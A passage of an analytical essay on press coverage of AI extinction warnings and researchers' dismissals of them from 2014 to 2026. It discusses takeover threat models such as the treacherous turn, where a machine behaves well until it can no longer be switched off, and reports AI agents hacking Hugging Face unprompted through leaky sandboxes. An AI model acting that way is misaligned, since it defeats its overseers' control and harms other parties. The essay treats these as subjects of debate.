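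The best support for the complaint about science fiction comes from *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022). Nguyen and Hekman used a program to sort 3,098 articles, published from 2010 to May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and Gizmodo, into 14 groups by vocabulary. The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015. The largest group, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture", with typical words such as "robot", "fiction", "story" and "novel". Some of these articles were about novels and art, so the figure doesn't show that a fifth of the coverage made real research look like fiction. Nguyen and Hekman also found that the tone became more critical over the decade, but the risks they searched for were biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation, not human extinction.

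Frightening stories can be common even when most coverage is positive. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, found that the two most common ways of presenting AI were as social progress and as a Pandora's box, yet most of the stories were positive. Coverage of some specialised subjects showed hardly any fear. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles about AI in health and found that 78 were positive and four were negative.

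### A darker reading of 2014

Sean Jones, a master's student at the University of Alberta, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (2015), Jones searched the websites of the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Sydney Morning Herald* and the *Toronto Star* for articles from 2014 containing the words "artificial intelligence". Jones found the coverage mainly negative and thought it difficult to find an article that didn't refer to a film in its text or photographs. None of the films or books mentioned portrayed AI positively. Because Jones looked at photographs as well as words, the study is better evidence about Terminator imagery than any sentiment score.

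Much of the disagreement with the other studies comes from the choice of articles. Jones's search produced 340. He removed duplicates, irrelevant articles and those that said little about AI, and concentrated on 105 with long arguments about its possible good or bad outcomes. This would have excluded most everyday AI stories, which make the other studies' results so favourable. Both results may well be right, since most articles about AI could have been favourable even if most of those that argued about its future expressed worry.

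Not all the worry in these articles was about superintelligence, though. The most common theme in Jones's articles was competition, which covered autonomous weapons, jobs lost to machines, rivalry with China and the power of Google. Readers would have found plenty of anxiety but perhaps little about Bostrom's ideas.

Jones was also quick to see negativity. The *New York Times* had praised self-driving cars because a robot doesn't drink or fall asleep at the wheel, and Jones read this as a sign of unease about losing control. Jones also counted articles as negative if they listed what AI could do before what it couldn't, although a nervous reader might find that order reassuring. Jones worked alone and did not publish a tally of positive and negative articles, so another person could read the same 105 articles and find them less negative.

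### Readers, headlines and ordinary bad news

All of these researchers gave every article in a sample the same weight, though some articles are read far more than others. Suppose a website publishes nine friendly stories about new products, each with 1,000 readers, and one about the end of humanity with 100,000. That one story is a tenth of the coverage but accounts for more than nine-tenths of the reading. A few widely shared stories about Musk or Hawking could have dominated what people read in 2014 in the same way, and a count of articles would not show it.

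The studies' choice of newspapers may well make the press look more sober than it was. Most studies of AI coverage use American or British sources, and Ryazanov and colleagues pointed out that the wider public tends to get its news from free websites, not from quality papers behind a paywall. Cools and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out popular newspapers. One would expect to find red-eyed robots in both the free websites and the popular papers.

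Headlines can also be darker than the articles below them. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, a large study of headlines from around the world found that most were neutral, but more were negative than positive. Complaints about frightening AI news continued after 2015. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues were still studying how news spreads fear of AI in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (2025).

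News on any subject is often negative, so gloomy articles about AI are evidence of bias only if AI gets worse treatment than other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) made this comparison for 2022 to 2024, using language models to judge the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects. They estimated that in North America 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the others. Neither Fast and Horvitz nor Chuan and colleagues made such a comparison, so their work can't show whether AI got unusually harsh treatment in 2014 and 2015.

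### Doom and mockery

Doom did not dominate press coverage of AI as a whole, at least in the large newspapers that researchers have sampled. The complaint that it did is closer to the truth for articles that debated the long-term future of AI, which were probably the ones that AI researchers noticed and resented. The fear of losing control of AI was also becoming more common.

There is much less evidence on the opposite complaint, that the press mocked the warnings, because none of these researchers counted debunking articles. Most such articles would presumably be among the 34 about threats in the sample by Chuan and colleagues. A rough upper limit is therefore the size of that group, which also includes the alarming articles and is less than a tenth of the sample. Articles like Sofge's seem to have been a small part of newspaper coverage of AI, though they may have been a large part of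 the coverage of the warnings. "Backlash" is a poor description of the press in general. It better fits certain columnists and the AI researchers whose ridicule reporters quoted, sometimes in the same stories that spread the alarm.

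## Why leading AI researchers dismissed the warnings

In November 2014 Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote a blog post advising people worried about dangerous AI to "relax" and "chill". A writer at Motherboard called the post an "internet suplex", after a wrestling throw. Most of the post, reprinted by Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), is a patient account of what robots could not yet do.

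Many of the public dismissals combined a joke that reporters could quote with an argument. The jokes are not evidence about whether a machine could escape human control, and neither is the complaint that Musk and Hawking were not AI experts, but the arguments might be. Researchers argued that the danger was centuries away, that existing systems could not lead to it, that a machine would not want to dominate anyone, and that talk of extinction distracted people from real harms.

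### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known joke. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and pollution might then kill some of them, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

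Ng told the same interviewer that he worried more about machines displacing workers, perhaps much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. In a later answer on Quora, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he repeated the Mars line but added that the people who build AI should take responsibility for the problems it causes.

The Mars comparison assumes that research on controlling very capable machines can safely wait. Suppose that research takes 30 years. If it starts in 2015 it ends in 2045, and if it starts in 2035 it ends in 2065. The danger is that the machines arrive before it ends. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The first row of the table uses those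 figures, with straight lines drawn between the dates. The other two rows use invented figures. The sceptic is 95% sure that human-level AI is centuries away and spreads the other 5% evenly over the 50 years from 2015.

| Forecaster | Chance AI arrives before 2045 | Chance AI arrives before 2065 | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed scientists (median) | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Sceptic | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
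| Someone certain that AI is centuries away | 0% | 0% | Nothing |

If the surveyed scientists were right, waiting would be reckless. For the sceptic, waiting adds only two percentage points to the chance of an unprepared arrival. But if one such arrival in ten ended in human extinction, those two points would mean an extra 1-in-500 chance of extinction. Only the person in the last row can safely wait. To justify waiting, Ng had to be nearly certain that advanced AI was far off, rather than just think it probable.

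Brooks, who also expected it to take centuries, cited good evidence that no one should be certain about the timing. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and that forecasters tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That is a fair objection to anyone who promised AI in 20 years, but it also applies to his own estimate of centuries. MIRI had made no such promise. It replied that Bostrom and many of its own researchers expected human-level AI later than the surveyed scientists did, and wanted to start early because they thought the safety problem would take several decades.

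Ng's joke tends to obscure his better point, that he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. If research done in 2015 was bound to be useless because nobody knew what the machines would look like, starting early would not bring the finishing date forward, and the two columns of the table would be the same. This argument depends on there being no useful work to do, and Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who had played down the January 2015 letter in comments to Popular Science, thought there was a little. He wanted "a few people" to try to define the problem of runaway AI, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster.

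Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, argued that the danger was improbable, however long people waited. Michael Shermer quoted his argument in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). For disaster to happen, people would have to build an AI equal to a human, the AI would have to understand how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to pull the plug. Needing every step does make disaster less likely. If each of the five were a coin toss, the chance would be 1 in 32, which is improbable, as Winfield said, but frighteningly high for extinction. The steps also aren't independent, since a machine that understands how it works is more likely to be able to improve itself.

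### No path from present systems

Ng also said that he saw no "realistic path" from the software of 2015 to a machine that threatened humanity. He gave the example of translation programs, which had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas.

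Other leading researchers agreed. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, published in March 2015, Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. LeCun called human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, Sherman (2015) quoted Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Palm Computing and then a machine-intelligence company. Hawkins predicted that there would be no intelligence explosion in "the coming decades", and thought people could easily change direction if a threat appeared.

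Brooks explained the gap in the most detail. A program could learn to pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba could find its way around a rearranged living room, but did not know that humans or houses existed. Faster computers alone would not fix this. People had built flying machines for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that took new mathematics as well as computing power.

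Selman objected that people new to the field confused what is possible in principle with what anyone can do in practice. Many problems in computing become exponentially harder as they get larger. A planner with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations to consider, and one with 40 has about a trillion. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle only 20 more choices in the same time. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance may rise so steeply that a machine's improvements to itself soon dwindle. This is a serious objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one to the idea that machines could outdo people, because people don't search through every combination either.

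Brundage pointed out that a list of what AI could not yet do was no answer to a warning about future machines. The lack of a path today is a reason not to worry only if finding one would take a long time. Ng gave a reason to doubt this in his Quora answer, where he wrote that his group hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, and that "none of us can predict when there will be one".

A leading expert can dismiss a technology just before someone finds a way to achieve it, as happened in nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later, as MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. This one case doesn't show that AI was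 near, and a historian could no doubt find as many predicted breakthroughs that never came.

### Programmers and mathematicians

In January 2015, Selman thought that computers might match people at tasks such as speech and vision within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure that they would become great programmers or mathematicians, and said that the barriers "may actually be fundamental".

The limits these researchers saw in AI were not fundamental. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In November the testing organisation METR reported that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,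 2026). Most of METR's tasks involve software. Even LeCun, who said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, made an exception for mathematics and software development (Park, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

This weakens Ng's Mars comparison. Eleven years after he made it, machines were doing work that Selman had thought they might never do, so nobody in 2015 had good reason to treat the chance of advanced AI within a few decades as negligible. The same evidence weakens the claim that there was no path. Deep learning, which Ng, LeCun and their colleagues were already using in 2015, still underpins the systems of 2026. Those systems needed new ideas, as Ng had said they would, but the ideas came within years.

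Brooks was more accurate about the physical abilities of machines than about their intelligence. He thought a dangerous AI would need dexterous hands or other tools to outmanoeuvre people, and in November 2026 Robohub was still reporting that experts considered AI in physical machines a grand challenge. How reassuring this is depends on whether a dangerous AI needs hands, and Tegmark had denied that it does.

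Events since 2015 have removed two reasons for ignoring the problem, but they don't establish how likely it is to end in disaster. A program can prove theorems without having goals of its own, and people may keep control of programs that do have them. Selman's point about growth is also still partly right, because excelling at mathematics is not the same as an intelligence explosion.

### Why a machine would want power

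Brooks also argued that an AI could not deliberately harm people without an intention to do something, and that deep learning did not give a machine any "intent" or "wants". The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thought that even a superhuman machine would not want power. In a November 2014 discussion on Edge, a website where scientists debate large questions, he wrote that people who expected it to were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, which is different from wanting something, and that despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate. In another Edge contribution, which Shermer quoted, Pinker suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

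LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. In their view, people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because intelligence helped our ancestors dominate one another, but intelligence doesn't create that drive any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are very intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. LeCun and Zador added that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct and can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

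MIRI's reply to Pinker was almost friendly. It pointed out that he had stated the orthogonality thesis, the first step in Bostrom's argument. The danger came from the next step, instrumental convergence. Arguments about elephants and testosterone don't address a machine that would seek power only as a means to other goals.

Russell made the same reply on Edge in a short essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, and added a mathematical reason why setting the goal is hard. A system that maximises a function of only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the designers of a chemical plant's control system set it to maximise output and forget to include the river in its goal. If dumping waste in the river frees even a little money for production, the system will dump as much as it can, without any aim of harming the fish. Russell compared this to the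 story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

LeCun and Zador's phrase "whatever goals we set for it" assumes that we can already specify goals correctly, which is the hard part. Selman wasn't worried about rebellious machines, but he did worry about this problem, and told Popular Science that it was reasonable to study how to stop systems from reaching their goals in ways nobody had anticipated. He was thinking of mortgage software and Russell of something far more capable, but they were describing the same fault.

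The remaining disagreement is about whether advanced AI will pursue goals persistently enough for any of this to matter, and whether people could stop it. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked whether humans wouldn't notice the trouble and turn the computers off. Bostrom's answer was the treacherous turn, in which a clever enough machine behaves well until people can no longer turn it off. The science writer Michael Chorost argued that a machine that wants things can be punished for behaving badly. That is true, but punishment also gives the machine a reason to act against whoever punishes it.

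Both sides could cite an incident from July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He considered such incidents entirely preventable, and better containment might have stopped this one. But his description is very close to Russell's story of Midas. The agents did damage in pursuit of a task, with no alpha-male psychology, though it doesn't follow that agents could take over the world.

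### Lanier's myth

The Edge discussion had begun with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had been chief scientist of a face-recognition company that Google bought. He was troubled by news reports of what Musk and Hawking had said. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that AI as a new kind of being didn't exist, and that believing in it did damage. This was a different kind of dismissal, which didn't depend on AI being far off or harmless.

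Lanier compared the belief to a religion whose followers await a threshold after which a supreme entity runs the world. Meanwhile, he argued, the myth serves a priesthood. His main example was automatic translation. The software matches new text against examples taken from millions of human translators, and it needs new examples every day because language changes. Companies don't pay the translators for them, and people who see the program as an independent mind forget these workers. He also blamed the myth for making people accept poor recommendations from websites, and for "AI winters", the periods when exaggerated promises lead to disappointment and ruined careers.

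All of this could be true and Bostrom could still be right. Translators can deserve payment for their work even if a later machine turns out to be dangerous. Lanier replied directly to the warnings with a thought experiment about small drones that anyone can print cheaply and use to kill people. He thought it did not matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent them out. He argued that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world, and that worrying about the program is "a massive misdirection".

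He had a point about that example, and the signatories of the July 2015 weapons letter would later worry about terrorists getting much the same drones. But he had chosen a case in which the program contributes almost nothing. MIRI replied that his argument was like saying humans rule the planet because of their limbs, when plenty of animals have stronger ones. Russell observed that a very capable system connected to the internet could reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. Restricting everything that a clever planner might use would be much harder than restricting one kind of drone.

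Russell thought that many of the Edge contributors were answering bad arguments, such as crude extrapolations from faster computer chips or stories about machines suddenly becoming conscious and evil, and ignoring better ones by Bostrom and others. He conceded that the bad arguments were common. He thought the field should change its aim from building intelligence to building intelligence that shares human values, but he didn't ask for regulation of basic research. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, later published a list of replies to critics that noted each critic's supposed mistakes. LeCun's were "timelines" and "malevolence confusion". The list is partisan, but those two labels fit many of the dismissals of 2014 and 2015.

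### The charge of distraction

Lanier's complaint that the warnings directed attention to the wrong place soon became common among AI researchers. The most quoted version came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, at a conference in London in June 2015. Suleyman said that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had completely overshadowed the debate. Mizroch (2015) reported the talk for the *Wall Street Journal* in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*.

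Mizroch began by writing that Google's researchers thought anyone who talked about AI destroying humanity was being "preposterous". But in the quotation further down, Suleyman used that word about spending time on consciousness and robot rights. Mizroch made the dismissal more extreme, as reporters had been doing with the warnings.

Suleyman took AI safety seriously. DeepMind had made its sale to Google conditional on an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use of its work. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), another contribution to Edge that year, called the safety and ethics of AI an important topic that everyone should think about very seriously. Suleyman complained that one kind of safety talk was crowding out another. His complaint would have been more persuasive if there had been more of the other kind at Google, which had only three or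 four people working on the ethics of AI and would not say who sat on the board. Suleyman told the audience that he had questioned this secrecy himself.

He still held this view in 2023, when *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) quoted him as saying that there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss. Michael Littman of Brown University, whom Sherman also quoted, had his own list of practical issues: trading programs that might crash the economy, power grids that might shut down, and biases that kept minorities out of the field. Ng pointed to jobs, and wrote that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". None of them offered evidence that anyone had neglected jobs or power grids because of Bostrom's warnings.

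Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, eventually tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

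Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If warnings of extinction distracted people from present harms, as critics claimed, participants who had just read about extinction should have cared less about those harms than the control group did. The table gives the changes in average ratings.

| What participants rated after the extinction headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
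|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The notes about chance account for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, a few of which are likely to look true by luck. The headlines clearly made people more worried about existential harm. Only one result, the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, suggests that the headlines distracted people from present harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause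 present harms than existential ones. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence against Suleyman's argument, which was about a debate among researchers, journalists and officials. A newspaper has limited pages and a parliament has limited hours, so an hour spent on superintelligence could displace an hour on biased software even if every member cared about both. Participants also read only five headlines in one sitting, far less than a year of news about Musk. Ng had complained about the misuse of resources, but Hoes and Gilardi did not measure budgets, laws or newspaper space.

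The charge was as popular as ever in September 2026. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) identifies the neglected harms as data centres and AI weapons. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus agreed that many of the risks were real but thought that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse (Marcus, 2026, subtitle of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

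### Who changed their minds

In March 2015 Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal told Popular Science that people in his field did worry about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it confused the public, might put off investors and students, and might lead some "crazy people" who believed in the danger to attack researchers. These concerns were reasonable, but they were about the effects of the warnings, and a true warning could have the same effects. George concluded that researchers had a duty to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality.

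For a while, skeptics cited these dismissals as evidence against the risk. Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, argued that most AI researchers dismissed the existential threat, whereas 97% of climate scientists accepted climate change. Pinker's book listed researchers who supposedly shared this view, but the critic Phil Torres reasonably disputed Russell's inclusion. Dismissal was also less common than Pinker supposed. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, which is too high to count as dismissing the danger.

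Two of the most eminent researchers later changed sides. Hinton began to call AI an existential threat in 2023, and both he and Bengio signed that year's statement on extinction. By 2024 Bengio, who had complained of fear-mongering, was publishing in the journal *Science* on how to manage extreme risks from AI. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for their work on deep learning, has not changed his mind. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul he argued that AI improves gradually and in separate fields, so no all-powerful machine can suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building a jet. This is a substantive argument, close to the one Hanson made against Bostrom in 2014.

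Ng's argument has changed more than his conclusion. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation. Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that he had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, whose caution about AI Brooks had praised in 2014, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term, and that the young people who resigned from AI companies over it were naive and wanted to feel virtuous. LeCun spoke of paranoia. In 2015 the researchers had mostly talked about what machines could not do, but by 2026 they said more about the motives and state of mind of the people giving the warnings. That may be a fair subject, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it.

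## The complaint that the people warning were not AI experts

In 2015 critics questioned the qualifications of the people who gave the warnings more often than their motives, though by 2026 they were questioning motives too. Hawking was a physicist, Musk and Gates were businessmen and Bostrom was a philosopher, so critics thought journalists should have asked AI researchers instead. Their criticism of the journalists had some merit, because editors had put Hawking in their headlines for his fame, which had nothing to do with computers.

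The complaint is a reason not to worry only under two assumptions, both of which critics tended to make. The first is that AI researchers themselves were unworried, and the second is that building AI systems makes someone good at judging what far more powerful ones might do decades later.

### "Poisoning the well"

In March 2015 Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced fears about AI. On 8 April Tim Oates, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, replied in TechCrunch with *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called Wozniak "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence" and accused him, along with Musk, Hawking and Gates, of "poisoning the well" out of fear of something they didn't truly understand.

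Oates had the credentials that they lacked, with 20 years of experience in AI according to UMBC's *Prof. Oates*. But one of the article's main arguments didn't depend on that experience. Oates wrote that a superhuman AI might find humans interesting, find them mildly annoying, or decide that they must all die. Oates considered these speculations equally plausible and found it a mystery why anyone gave more weight to the last. Bostrom had offered a reason, arguing that machines with very different goals would all have cause to seize resources. A reader could judge between the two arguments without knowing machine learning.

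CircleBack, where Oates was chief scientist, summarised another of the article's arguments, that AI would become catastrophic only if four highly improbable things happened together. This is close to Winfield's argument about the many steps to disaster. Nine days later, in *Why We Shouldn’t Fear Artificial Intelligence*, Oates (2015) complained that the media were mixing the "Doomsday theories" of billionaires and physicists with legitimate concerns about privacy.

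Other writers also contrasted famous amateurs with real experts. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected examples in his May 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Popular Science had assured its readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future. The interview with Ng's joke about Mars introduced him as someone who builds AI for a living, unlike Musk and Hawking. The writer Ramez Naam asked on the economics blog Marginal Revolution what "actual AI researchers" thought, and quoted Ng, LeCun and others who were unconcerned. Alexander complained that these articles kept quoting the same few people and never mentioned that other researchers disagreed.

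### "Who speaks for AI?"

Many researchers felt that the public wasn't hearing from their field at all. On 29 July 2015, the day after Russell and Walsh announced the weapons letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires, the conference held a panel on the problem. IJCAI's announcement, *Who speaks for AI?* (2015), said that "ill-informed speculation" was widespread because nobody had the authority to answer it. Most of the panellists and several other researchers then wrote up their views in *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), which the newsletter *AI Matters* published that December.

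Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the panel, had joked over coffee for more than 25 years about "plain bonkers" reports on AI. He thought the recent ones were different because they quoted public figures with "impeccable scientific credentials". He believed that AI researchers knew what the technology could do and where it was going but had contributed nothing to the debate, and he called the silence of their professional societies "deafening".

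Wooldridge was right about the societies but not about the researchers. Russell had co-written the first warning and was on Wooldridge's panel. Wooldridge also described the warnings as being about an "imminent" risk, although neither Hawking nor Gates had said the danger was close.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University was more concerned about the image of the field. In *Don’t think of a Killer Robot* (2015), his statement to the panel, he remarked on the "whiplash inducing speed" with which the press had gone from calling AI a disappointment to fearing that it would take over. He blamed people outside AI and over-the-top reporting, but thought researchers were partly complicit, since so much of the coverage of that conference had been about autonomous weapons. He wanted researchers to emphasise the benefits of AI. The theme of the next year's programme, which he was in charge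 of, would be "Human-Aware AI", though he admitted that something about stopping the risks might have suited the mood of the press better. His advice was about publicity, and whether it was good depends on how large the risks were, which he did not discuss.

The others disagreed about whether anyone should speak for the field. Peter Stone of the University of Texas wanted a spokesperson or committee that would survey a society's members and publish minority opinions too. Charles Isbell and Michael Littman regretted that no scientific voice offered a "clear riposte" when Hollywood stirred up fears of Skynet. Barbara Grosz of Harvard thought it irresponsible for a society to present an opinion as its own when only some members held it. She also said that serious discussion of the risks wasn't reaching the public. Russell thought societies could take positions if their members decided on them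 democratically, and pointed out that molecular biologists had put strict limits on some of their own experiments in 1975. He added that the media usually gave individual scientists little attention compared with politicians and celebrities.

Maria Gini of the University of Minnesota questioned how much AI researchers should decide. She described a driverless car that must either hit another car or swerve into a pole. Somebody has to choose the values that go into its software, and she thought this should be society at large, not AI researchers. With the warnings, too, a researcher may know better than Hawking what a machine can do, but has no special authority on how large a risk of disaster is acceptable.

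Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest membership society, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, had already published much the kind of measured response that Wooldridge wanted. *Rise of Concerns about AI* appeared in October 2015 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. In his piece for Eaton and colleagues, Dietterich explained that he and Horvitz had sought to put long-term fears into perspective and to raise more immediate concerns for researchers and companies to deal with. Neither man thought the long-term question was silly, however. Horvitz had told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify some time and effort even if the chance of the feared scenarios was small.

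### The researchers on Alexander's list

Russell was the most awkward case for the claim that real experts weren't worried. He and Peter Norvig had written the standard AI textbook, which 1,200 universities used. A machine learning researcher could still discount him because he did not specialise in deep learning, which had produced most of the recent progress. He was best known for the textbook and for work on probability and rational decisions.

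That objection is harder to make against some of the other people on the list Alexander published on Slate Star Codex. The list has ten living researchers, all professors or well-regarded scientists in industry, and two dead ones, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the world's most advanced neural networks, had written that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it), had warned that "superintelligent slaves" would become "superintelligent adversaries". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s, though he said many people wouldn't accept that this had happened. He expected the risks to start to matter in practice after that point.

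The list is weak evidence of worry because Alexander included researchers who expected either extreme danger or a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines overtake people and change the world beyond recognition. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, was on it because he expected machines to surpass humans by 2050, but he welcomed them as our heirs. Andrew Davison of Imperial College London took the singularity very seriously but offered few opinions on whether it would be good or bad. A list of a dozen eminent researchers also can't show what thousands of others thought, though it does refute the claim that no genuine expert was worried.

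Alexander didn't want to start a contest between two lists of famous names, because he thought the two sides hardly disagreed. Both sceptics and believers said that a few bright people should start on the problem but nobody should panic or ban AI research. LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions.

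This was a little too simple. Ng, for one, saw nothing useful to do about the problem in 2015. Alexander himself acknowledged a serious disagreement about whether AI might improve so suddenly that the work would have to be finished beforehand. But he was right that journalists had made the two camps look further apart than they were.

### How the demand for credentials moved

Alexander became interested in AI risk in about 2007. He recalled that people at the time told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Gates, Musk and hundreds of academics and investors said they were concerned, people replied instead that a few academics and businesspeople might believe this stuff, but never the real experts.

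Alexander's list met the new demand, but one of his readers soon raised another objection. The reader argued that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as optimists about life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that it was fine to distrust AI researchers as biased, or to distrust outsiders as ignorant, but that anyone who did both had "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

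Another reader objected that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically possible, but someone who trusts neither group can't cite Ng or LeCun as a reason to relax, and has to judge Bostrom's argument for themselves. The suspicion about who chooses to work in AI also applies to the sceptics, since people who think AI is dangerous may well choose another career.

Since then the people giving the warnings have changed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced AI if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In September several of the field's pioneers backed a warning by Paul Christiano, by then a researcher at Anthropic, of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very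 near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Critics could not say that these people had no connection to AI. That month Ng made nearly the opposite complaint, that the warnings were public relations. Executives do have commercial motives, so his complaint has some basis, but Hawking had no such motives, and critics had told the press to ask the industry instead.

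### Two polls and one misunderstanding

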